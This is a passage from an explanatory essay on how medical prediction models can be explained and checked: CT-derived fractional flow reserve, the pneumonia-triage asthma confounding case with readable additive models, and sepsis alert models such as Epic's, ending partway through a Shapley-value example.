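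The MACHINE registry, a study of 351 patients and 525 arteries at five centres, found the same pattern. The network's estimates correlated with a simulation's at 0.997, and the two methods distinguished abnormal arteries from normal ones equally well. The network classified 78% of arteries correctly, compared with 58% for doctors judging the scan by eye. *Clinical Applications of Fractional Flow Reserve Derived from Computed Tomography* (Chan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the network's estimates and pressure-wire measurements.

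The network reproduces the simulation's results far more accurately than the simulation predicts the wire's measurement. Most of the network's error in predicting that measurement must therefore come from something it shares with the simulation, such as the traced outline or the boundary conditions, or from the wire itself.

### Does a copy inherit the explanation?

Suppose the network gives an artery an FFR of 0.72 and a doctor asks why. An engineer could run the simulation on the same artery, get 0.72 or very close to it, and point to the pressure lost in the narrowing. This justifies the number without describing how the network reached it, just as the original table justified the aircraft networks' outputs. The explanation is more useful to a doctor than a comparison of expected costs would be to a pilot, because friction and eddies also reduce the pressure in the real artery.

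The justification is limited, though, because the network learned only from the artery shapes that Itu and colleagues generated, whereas the Navier–Stokes equations apply to any shape. A patient with a bypass graft or an unusual pattern of branches might have arteries unlike any of those. This difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on is called distribution shift. The network would still produce a number, with no indication that it no longer matched the simulation.

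The network also can't account for changes in premises that aren't among its inputs. Severe anaemia makes blood thinner. If the viscosity fell from 0.0035 to 0.0025 Pa·s in the example with a 1 mm narrowing, and nothing else changed, the FFR would rise from 0.72 to 0.77. An engineer can enter the new viscosity in a simulation, but a network whose inputs describe only anatomy has no input for it, just as the line fitted to falling stones had no term for gravity. The engineer would have to repeat the training simulations with thinner blood and retrain the network.

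Near the threshold, a tiny copying error could change the decision. If the simulation gives 0.802 and the network gives 0.799, physics does not explain why the patient's result counts as abnormal. The difference hardly matters medically, because no doctor should treat the two values differently.

All of these failures are easy to detect by running the simulation, which took just over three minutes in the 2016 study. A hospital could use the network for most patients and the simulation for unusual anatomy or a disputed result.

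### Networks without a simulation

DEEPVESSEL FFR, made by Keya Medical, estimates FFR without simulating flow. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) product summary republished by Innolitics, one network traces the arteries on the scan, and human analysts correct the tracing where necessary. Other networks then estimate the FFR along each artery from the tracing and the scan. In a test on 311 arteries in 244 patients, the product's estimates matched the wire measurements in 86.8% of arteries on whether FFR was 0.80 or below.

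The FDA cleared DEEPVESSEL under the category "Coronary Vascular Physiologic Simulation Software" as substantially equivalent to HeartFlow's product (FDA, 2022). The two products have similar inputs, outputs and uses, but an engineer trying to explain a DEEPVESSEL result by deduction would have no flow equations to start from.

The FDA summary doesn't give the number of training examples or the source of their FFR values. That source affects what can be explained. Mora and colleagues note that some networks of this kind have learned from simulated values and others from wire measurements. If a network learned from simulations, their explanation could also apply to its estimates, within the limits above. A network that learned from wire measurements might be more accurate than any simulation, because it could pick up signs in the scan of something the simulation leaves out. But where it disagreed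 with the simulation, fluid mechanics would only provide a separate estimate, without explaining the network's.

A doctor can still check whether the estimated FFR drops at the narrowing, because DEEPVESSEL's report shows the estimate along each artery. If it dropped sharply in a wide, smooth stretch instead, fluid mechanics would give the doctor good reason to distrust the estimate. It is harder to test what would happen if the narrowing were wider. With a simulation, an engineer can edit the artery's outline and run it again, but these networks also take the scan as input, and the scan would still show the original narrowing.

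Other products rely less on fluid mechanics. DAIC (2026), a cardiology trade publication, reported on 21 October that the FDA had cleared Elucid's FFR-IQ. Mora and colleagues describe an earlier Elucid model that estimates FFR from the shape of the artery and the composition of the plaque, the fatty or chalky deposit that narrows it. Neither hand formula includes plaque composition. It may still help predict FFR, perhaps because a diseased artery wall widens less, but someone would have to demonstrate that mechanism before plaque composition could explain a patient's result.

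### Doubts about the physics

The physics-based explanation is only as accurate as its boundary conditions, and most of the vessels they describe do not appear on the scan. Imaging can show only about 5% of the coronary vessels, according to Qu and colleagues, because the rest are too small. If a patient's small vessels are diseased, adenosine may not open them as far as the model assumes. In the example, the flow through the 1 mm narrowing might then reach only 1.0 mL/s instead of 1.5, and the FFR would be 0.84 instead of 0.72 for the same narrowing.

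*Non‐invasive coronary CT angiography‐derived fractional flow reserve* tested four simulation methods on ten patients and found that the results depended most on the boundary conditions and on how the model divided the flow among the branches. One of the simplified flow models came closer to the wire measurements than the full three-dimensional model did. Ten patients are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that solving the equations more exactly would not help much while the boundary conditions remain uncertain.

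The outline of the artery is another weak premise. In the table above, increasing the width of the narrowing from 1.0 to 1.1 mm raises the FFR from 0.72 to 0.82 and reverses the decision. Standard CT scanners resolve details of roughly half a millimetre, and calcium in the artery wall looks larger on the scan than it is and can hide the true edge. Mortada and colleagues report that some studies found more false alarms in heavily calcified arteries, though a large Chinese trial found that calcium made little difference to overall accuracy.

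Learned models now often help to trace that outline. According to Chan and colleagues, artificial intelligence and technicians both process a scan before HeartFlow simulates the flow. In *Automating fractional flow reserve (FFR) calculation from CT scans*, Chakshu, Carson and colleagues (2021) removed all the manual work by using a learned method that extracts the arteries and passes them to a flow simulation. An explanation of the result would then begin with "the artery is 1.0 mm wide here", and the only reason for that width might be that a network drew the edge there.

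Calculating blood flow from an outline of the artery resembles a car applying a braking formula to the output of its perception system. However, a radiologist has time during the patient's appointment to lay the outline over the scan and correct it, whereas nobody could have corrected the car's labels in the last six seconds before the Tempe crash.

### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network has the equations built into its training. In a typical design, it takes a position in the artery and a moment in the heartbeat, and outputs the pressure and velocity there. Training reduces an error that measures both how far these outputs are from any available data and how badly they violate the Navier–Stokes equations. For the falling stone, this would mean penalising a fitted curve wherever its acceleration differed from 9.81 m/s².

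Thakur, Roper and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to coronary flow in *PUNCH*, using a network that also accounts for uncertainty. *Physics-Informed Hemodynamic Modeling for Data-Free Prediction and Sparse-Data Assimilation* (2026) covers prediction from the equations without flow data and prediction that combines the equations with a few measurements.

The parameters of such a network are no easier to interpret than those of any other, but its outputs are easier to check. Anyone can calculate how much its pressures and velocities violate the equations at each point. If the violations are small everywhere and the boundary conditions are right for the patient, the outputs are an approximate solution, and fluid mechanics explains them about as well as it would explain a conventional simulation. The network that Itu and colleagues trained cannot be checked this way because it outputs only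 an FFR value, not the flow that would produce it.

Training may reduce the average violation of the flow equations while leaving a large one in a small region such as the narrowing, so a checker would need to look there specifically. Checking an estimate against the equations also can't detect a wrong outline of the artery or a wrong assumption about the small vessels, because a perfect solution for the wrong artery still satisfies the equations.

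### Accuracy near the threshold

*Cardiac CT for personalized phenotyping in stable coronary artery disease* cites a meta-analysis of 43 studies and 5,236 patients, in which FFR computed from CT classified 82.2% of cases correctly when checked against pressure-wire measurements. But accuracy depends heavily on the computed value. Mora and colleagues cite an earlier review of 908 arteries in which the computed result was correct 98% of the time above 0.90 and 86% of the time below 0.60, but only about 46% of the time between 0.70 and 0.80. Every value in that last range counts as abnormal, so more than half of those arteries were normal when measured with the wire.

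The simulation's explanation is equally clear for an artery with an FFR of 0.75 and one with an FFR of 0.50, so a reader can't tell from it that the 0.75 result is much less reliable. An uncertainty estimate would help, such as a range of FFR values for plausible outlines and flows. For borderline results, Mortada and colleagues suggest looking at how much FFR drops across the narrowing itself. A drop of more than 0.12 makes a serious restriction more likely, whereas a gradual decline along the whole artery can produce the same final value without any single narrowing causing it.

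Mortada and colleagues observe that overall accuracy has stayed at about 80% since 2014, although computation has become much faster. This would be expected if the errors come mainly from the premises rather than the calculation.

Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the wire measurement. Hafez and colleagues point out that the wire's reading depends on where the cardiologist places it, whether the sensor drifts, and whether the drug has fully opened the small vessels. Qu and colleagues report that FFR disagrees with other measures of blood supply in about 32% of cases. So a computed value that differs from the wire's reading is not always wrong.

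### What happened to patients

Randomised trials have tested whether computed FFR improves decisions, and both physics-based and learned models have done fairly well. In the Dutch FUSION trial, researchers assigned 528 patients with a narrowing of 50–90% to usual care or to HeartFlow's analysis. The American College of Cardiology's *JACC Studies at ESC Congress 2026 Examine FFRct, Plaque Volume and EAT* (2026) reports that after 90 days, 18% of the HeartFlow group had undergone catheterisation that found no serious blockage, compared with 33% under usual care.

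Hodson (2026), in *Trial Shows FFRCT Analysis Reduces Unnecessary Invasive Heart Procedures*, reports from the company's announcement that the proportions had risen to 22% and 39% at one year. In total, 43% of the HeartFlow group had undergone catheterisation, compared with 61% of the other group, but 20% of each group had received a stent or bypass surgery. The analysis seems to have reduced catheterisation without reducing treatment. The announcement describes HeartFlow's product as an AI platform, although it uses fluid mechanics to calculate its final number.

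The TARGET trial tested DEEPVESSEL on 1,216 patients at six Chinese hospitals, as Healio's *On-site FFR-CT using machine learning reduces invasive procedures in stable CAD* (2023) reports. Here too the researchers counted catheterisations that did not lead to treatment, including those that found a blockage. Of all patients in the DEEPVESSEL group, 20% had one, against 37% under standard care. However, more patients in the DEEPVESSEL group received a stent or surgery (50% against 43%), and their symptoms did not improve more than those of patients under standard care.

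The trials counted different things in different populations, so they do not show which method is better. Mortada and colleagues found few direct comparisons between the approved products and drew no strong conclusion about whether those products are equivalent.

Neither trial found a significant difference in major events such as heart attacks and deaths. *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* notes a consistent but statistically non-significant sign of more heart attacks in some groups whose care was guided by computed FFR. If larger trials confirm it, doctors will want to know whether the patients affected had misleadingly high values. If a value came from a simulation, investigators could redraw the artery's outline on the scan, vary the assumed flow and see which change would have brought the result below 0.80. With a network such as DEEPVESSEL, they could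 still redraw the outline, but they would need a separate simulation to find out whether the flow assumptions mattered.

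## Pneumonia triage: a readable model that learned a misleading pattern

A blood-flow simulation starts from laws of motion that apply to any artery. No comparable laws predict whether a person with pneumonia will survive, so models have to learn to predict this from the records of earlier patients. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several such models for triage, which here means deciding which patients need a hospital bed. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that implied some of the most vulnerable patients could be sent home.

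### The records and the models

Treating pneumonia at home costs far less than treating it in hospital, and patients with mild cases are usually more comfortable at home. The researchers wanted to identify as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home. Their data came from 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Each record had about 46 inputs, such as age, temperature, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma.

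*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that learned the rules. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. A second program chose which rules to keep, based on how much worse it is to label a patient who dies "low risk" than to label a survivor "high risk". When the researchers counted the first mistake as 30 times as bad, the rules classed 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk. Fifteen of those patients died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%.

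*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared the rule learner with seven other methods, including a neural network and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. When the researchers set each model to pick out about 30% of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died, whichever model they used. The models differed much more in size. The smallest had ten parameters, the neural network had about 600, and the rule sets averaged 204 rules.

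Every patient in these records was in hospital, but the models were meant to help decide who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this assumption with a randomised trial because sending severely ill patients home would have been unethical.

### How treatment made asthma look protective

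*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the rule learner found a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The 1990s papers do not mention this rule. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

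Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they don't get intensive care and 5% die if they do, and that 10% of patients without asthma die. A hospital treats 1,000 patients with asthma and 9,000 without. Its doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send 900 of the 1,000 to intensive care.

| Invented patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
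|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, no intensive care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All with asthma | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |

A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will predict a 6.5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all 1,000 patients with asthma will go home without intensive care, and 200 of them will die instead of 65. Asthma looks protective in this example whenever more than two-thirds of patients with asthma receive intensive care.

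This is confounding by treatment, in which records mix the effect of an illness with the effect of the care it prompts. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because they received the same care.

None of the 46 inputs in the real data recorded whether a patient received intensive care. Adding that input might not have been enough, because doctors choose who receives intensive care. If the 100 invented patients outside intensive care had been the mildest cases, perhaps only 8% of them would have died, and the 20% risk would not have appeared in any group in the records.

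### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers considered them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, because it was in the data. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

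An engineer can test a network for any pattern they suspect, for example by changing the asthma input from "no" to "yes" and checking whether the predicted risk falls. With a readable model, people can find the pattern without suspecting it first. The logistic regression had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could see this as a negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

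Caruana and colleagues cite results from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) to show how much this choice reduced accuracy. That study covered 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home, and predicted death, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has a bad outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

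The best neural network scored 0.863, and a readable set of 35 rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse. Logistic regression scored only 0.774, but this larger gap overstates how much worse readable models predict. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as many training patients, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way it selected inputs may explain the later drop.

The 2005 study also estimated that using the network could save about $1.5 billion a year by reducing admissions from 59% of patients to 43%. But doctors had admitted 132 of the test patients whom using the network would have kept at home. The estimate assumes that these patients would have done equally well at home, which is the kind of assumption that failed for patients with asthma.

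A readable rule from the same hospital records did reach doctors. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) uses data from the 14,199 patients to derive a score that sorts people into five risk classes. Asthma does not change a patient's score.

### Building and reading an additive model

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

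score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline, x₁ might be the patient's age, and f₁ is the curve that converts age into points. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability of death, so a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. Each additional point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

A computer can build the curves from data as follows.

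1. Set the baseline to match the overall death rate, and start with every curve flat at zero.
2. Take one input, such as age, and divide the patients into a few ranges where the model's predictions are too high or too low. Adjust the age curve slightly in each range.
3. Do the same for the next input, and keep cycling through them all until the predictions stop improving.
4. Look for pairs of inputs whose combined effect the separate curves miss, and add a term for each of the strongest pairs. The pneumonia model uses 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.
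5. Repeat the process on random samples of the patients and average the results. The differences between samples show roughly how uncertain each curve is.

People read the model by looking at its curves. The age curve is flat at −0.27 until about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. If the fever adds exactly one point and all other terms are zero, an 86-year-old with this fever has a score of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. A 40-year-old with the same fever has a 19% risk. The model computes exactly these sums, so the explanation is complete and faithful.

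Readability did not reduce accuracy here. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and two harder-to-read methods that combine many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849).

The curves also revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve included no patients with rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, apparently because the database stored normal values as zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, a problem the 1990s project had missed.

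### Correcting the asthma term

Like the earlier models, the additive model learned that asthma lowers risk. A clinician can correct this by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive, without changing the other terms. In the invented hospital, the learned term would be about −0.47. Setting it to zero would give patients with asthma the same 10% predicted risk as everyone else, which is still only half their 20% risk without intensive care. The correct value would be +0.81, but to calculate it, a real hospital would have to get the 20% figure from medical knowledge or another study.

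Deleting the asthma input and retraining could be less effective. Wheezing is also an input, and many people with asthma wheeze, so the new model might link wheezing to some of the misleadingly low risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs can change the curves for the remaining inputs.

Doctors could easily recognise that the asthma term was wrong because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nothing in the model itself shows that the asthma term is misleading while the cancer term, which raises the predicted risk, makes medical sense. A misleading pattern that matches expectations would be harder to catch. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. A reader who expects very old patients to have a higher risk might never ask whether part of the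 increase comes from how doctors treat them.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, recommends using readable models and excluding inputs that do not causally affect the outcome, and compares this to keeping hydrogen out of an airship. Excluding such inputs would not have removed asthma, which does affect survival. Clinicians also needed to know how asthma affects survival and what would happen if the treatment changed.

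### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for designing readable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret. An after-the-fact explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users cannot tell which.

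Rudin also argues that a model doesn't have to be complex to be accurate. On tabular data with meaningful inputs, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

Readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Readable models also make it easier to allow for missing information. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who could see that it was missing would know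 to take it into account.

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might require a black box, but had not encountered such a decision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always trying to build a readable model that is as accurate as the black box.

The pneumonia project supports Rudin's point about finding mistakes. But someone could also have found the asthma pattern in the neural network by plotting how its average output changed with each input. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), predictors built from such after-the-fact explanations performed nearly as well as the black box on the datasets tested. Such curves can therefore summarize a model well, but a reader still has to check whether they do so for the model in question.

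### Images and text

The pneumonia model's inputs included findings that someone had already recorded from the X-ray, such as fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lobe. An additive model that used the image directly would have a curve for the brightness of each pixel, but no single pixel has a medical meaning. Text raises a similar problem, because a word such as "no" can reverse the meaning of the words after it.

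Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages for images, where readability is harder to define, but thinks designers can still build some of it in. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, distinguishes a strong version of this approach, which uses only simple models, from a moderate one, which combines deep learning with readable parts. Grote thinks the strong version may be unworkable in medicine and finds the moderate one more promising. An example of the moderate version is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

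A radiologist could check whether a comparison with an earlier case makes sense, but the network would still have to learn from pixels what counts as similar. Only the steps after that would be readable, just as the braking formula explains only what a car does after its perception system has measured the gap.

### Trusting a readable model too much

People may trust a readable model more than they should. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be tempted to interpret their curves causally, although the curves show only correlations. A doctor can see exactly how asthma lowers the model's risk score, and could mistake that for an understanding of how asthma affects pneumonia.

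A hospital might also trust a model because it is readable, even if nobody has read all of it. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. They acknowledge that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a very large model, and suggest sorting the terms by importance. A misleading term that matters for only a few patients could rank low on that list, and reviewers might never reach it.

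### How much accuracy readability costs

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find that readable models lose little or no accuracy. Many use explainable boosting machines, the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues built. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8430 for the readable model and 0.8440 for the best black box. The readable model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that black box took 19 minutes.

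*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares models on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. Explainable boosting machines, which are readable, had the highest average AUC at 0.919, just ahead of two black boxes at 0.917. Two readable models that were more compact scored 0.911 and 0.905. A model short enough to take in at a glance may therefore be somewhat less accurate than a black box, even when a longer readable one is not.

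The loss is larger on some tasks. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model made of smooth curves. Given random pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs per thousand correctly. Part of this gap may come from the smooth curves, since Caruana and colleagues found that such curves missed detail in the pneumonia data and were less accurate than their own method.

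Adding combinations of inputs can help. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to choose which combinations an additive model should include, and reports that this narrows the gap with black boxes. But some of these combinations involve three or more inputs. A coloured grid can show the joint effect of two inputs, but the effect of four is much harder to show.

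No readable method is best for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression did best at predicting quantities, but no method consistently did best at sorting cases into two classes, such as "will survive" and "will die". A hospital would need to try several readable methods before concluding that a readable model would be less accurate for its purposes.

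These comparisons measure accuracy on data that may contain the same misleading patterns as the training data. In the invented hospital, a model that uses only asthma and treats it as protective has an AUC of 0.52. If the model is corrected so that asthma raises the risk, the AUC falls to 0.48, which is worse than guessing, although only the corrected model would keep patients with asthma in hospital. Caruana (2017) made a similar point in a talk about an imaginary model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95. Caruana said a hospital could not safely use it unless an expert could first understand and edit it.

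## Sepsis alerts: scores explained by the weight of each input

Many hospitals rely on learned models that the staff using them cannot read or edit. Some of the most widespread warn of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early, but early sepsis is hard to recognise. Its symptoms, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other illnesses, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. A typical alert shows that a patient's risk is high and lists the inputs that contributed most, usually identified by feature attribution. Nurses and doctors can read the list in seconds, but it doesn't show what would happen if they treated one of the items.

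### From vital signs to an alert

Several sepsis models add up the results of a set of decision trees. A toy version with three trees would score a 70-year-old patient as follows.

1. The score starts at −3.5, which corresponds to a risk of 3%.
2. One tree checks lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The patient's level is above 2 mmol/L, which adds 1.2.
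3. Another tree checks whether systolic blood pressure is below 100 mmHg and, if so, whether the heart rate is above 110. Both are true, which adds 1.3. With a slower heart rate, it would have added only 0.4.
4. The last tree adds 0.3 because the patient is over 65.
5. The total is −0.7. The formula that the pneumonia model used to turn scores into probabilities gives a risk of 33%.

During training, the computer adds one tree at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier trees left. A real model can have hundreds of trees, and blood pressure may appear in many of them, each time combined with different inputs. So no single curve describes the effect of blood pressure, unlike in the pneumonia model, where a doctor could inspect one curve for each input.

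The software repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. At UC San Diego, a model called COMPOSER sends alerts to nurses in the emergency department. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, the nurse sees the risk score next to the inputs that contributed most to it. The nurse then chooses a response, such as "No Infection Suspected" or "Will Notify MD Immediately".

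### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known sepsis model comes from Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals and health systems were using Epic's medical records software in 2021. The first version of the model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, a kind of model that people can read, but Epic kept the details proprietary.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

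Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. Its inputs also included antibiotic orders, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, at two emergency departments in Houston, the model caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

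In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses decision trees and lets hospitals train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They compared the two versions at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
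|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. This is hard to avoid when a condition is rare. If 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 18 patients with sepsis and 97 without. Staff also see repeated alerts for the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual predictions.

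Even the number of sepsis cases depends on the definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,832 cases in 198,494 visits by one standard definition, 3,881 by another and 2,366 by a third. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. When Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, the AUC under the most common research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model seems to work less well before anyone suspects sepsis, when a warning would be most useful, although part of the drop may come from the change in which patients were compared.

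By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

### Tools with FDA authorisation

In April 2024, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, became the first AI tool for sepsis to receive FDA authorisation (FDA, 2024). A doctor orders it like a blood test for a patient who may have a serious infection. It uses up to 22 measurements to assign the patient to one of four risk categories, and the results page shows which measurements weighed most heavily. Its designers left out treatments and other decisions by staff, so it can't use an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis, as Epic's first version could.

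Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, report an AUC of 0.82 for the ImmunoScore in 6,027 patients, compared with 0.72 for a standard score of organ damage. Several of the researchers work for Prenosis. The result isn't directly comparable with the results for Epic's model, because doctors already suspected a serious infection in all of these patients and more than a third had sepsis.

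In April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a tool from Bayesian Health that monitors all adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It uses 115 inputs and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High", with a summary of clinical factors that may have contributed.

### Effects on patients

An accurate alert helps only if staff respond in time and the patient would otherwise have waited longer for treatment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients at two emergency departments before and after COMPOSER was introduced. Afterwards, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The rate had been 10.3% before, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical model's prediction that the rate would have risen. Deaths fell significantly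 at only one of the two sites, and the study had no comparison department without the alert during the same months.

COMPOSER generated only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, partly because it labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient is too unlike those in its training data. This also gives some protection against distribution shift. The nurses saw the top inputs with each alert, but the study can't show whether these made any difference because no comparison group saw only the score.

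Medical Device Network reports that patients were 18% less likely to die when doctors responded promptly to an alert from Bayesian Health's system. The figure compares prompt responses with slow ones, and doctors may respond faster to some kinds of patient than to others. As with asthma and pneumonia, the records don't separate the effect of the care from the reasons for giving it.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 598 emergency patients at one hospital. They reported in 2022 that patients whose care team saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other group. The model may therefore have helped these patients despite its poor accuracy elsewhere, though one small trial is weak evidence.

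In 2025, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published a much larger trial, covering about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched on an alert in random order, and after adjustment, patients' risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert on. The alert used a rule that anyone could explain completely in one sentence, rather than a learned model with hundreds of trees. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state.

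### How Shapley values divide up a score

The most popular way to weigh the inputs of a complex model comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A program called SHAP applies this rule to models by treating the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings. The Sepsis ImmunoScore is one tool that uses SHAP.

Suppose Model A has only two inputs, high lactate and low blood pressure. It assigns a risk of 0.1 to a patient with neither sign, 0.2 to a patient with either one alone, and 0.7 to a patient with both. We explain the 0.7 by starting from a patient with neither sign and adding the signs one at a time.

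1. If we add high lactate first, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so lactate gets 0.1. Adding low pressure then raises it to 0.7, so pressure gets 0.5.
2. If we add low pressure first, pressure gets 0.1 and lactate gets 0.5.
3. The Shapley value is the average over all orders. Each sign gets (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3.

The shares add up to the whole output, since 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7. The same rule applies with more inputs, but the amount of computation grows quickly. The 22 inputs of the Sepsis ImmunoScore have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and 115 inputs would have about 4 × 10³⁴. Programs therefore estimate the shares from a sample of combinations or use shortcuts that work for decision trees.

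Model B gives the same risks as Model A when a patient has neither sign or both, but it gives 0.4 when the patient has only one. Each sign adds 0.3 whichever is added first, so its share is again 0.3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High lactate only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
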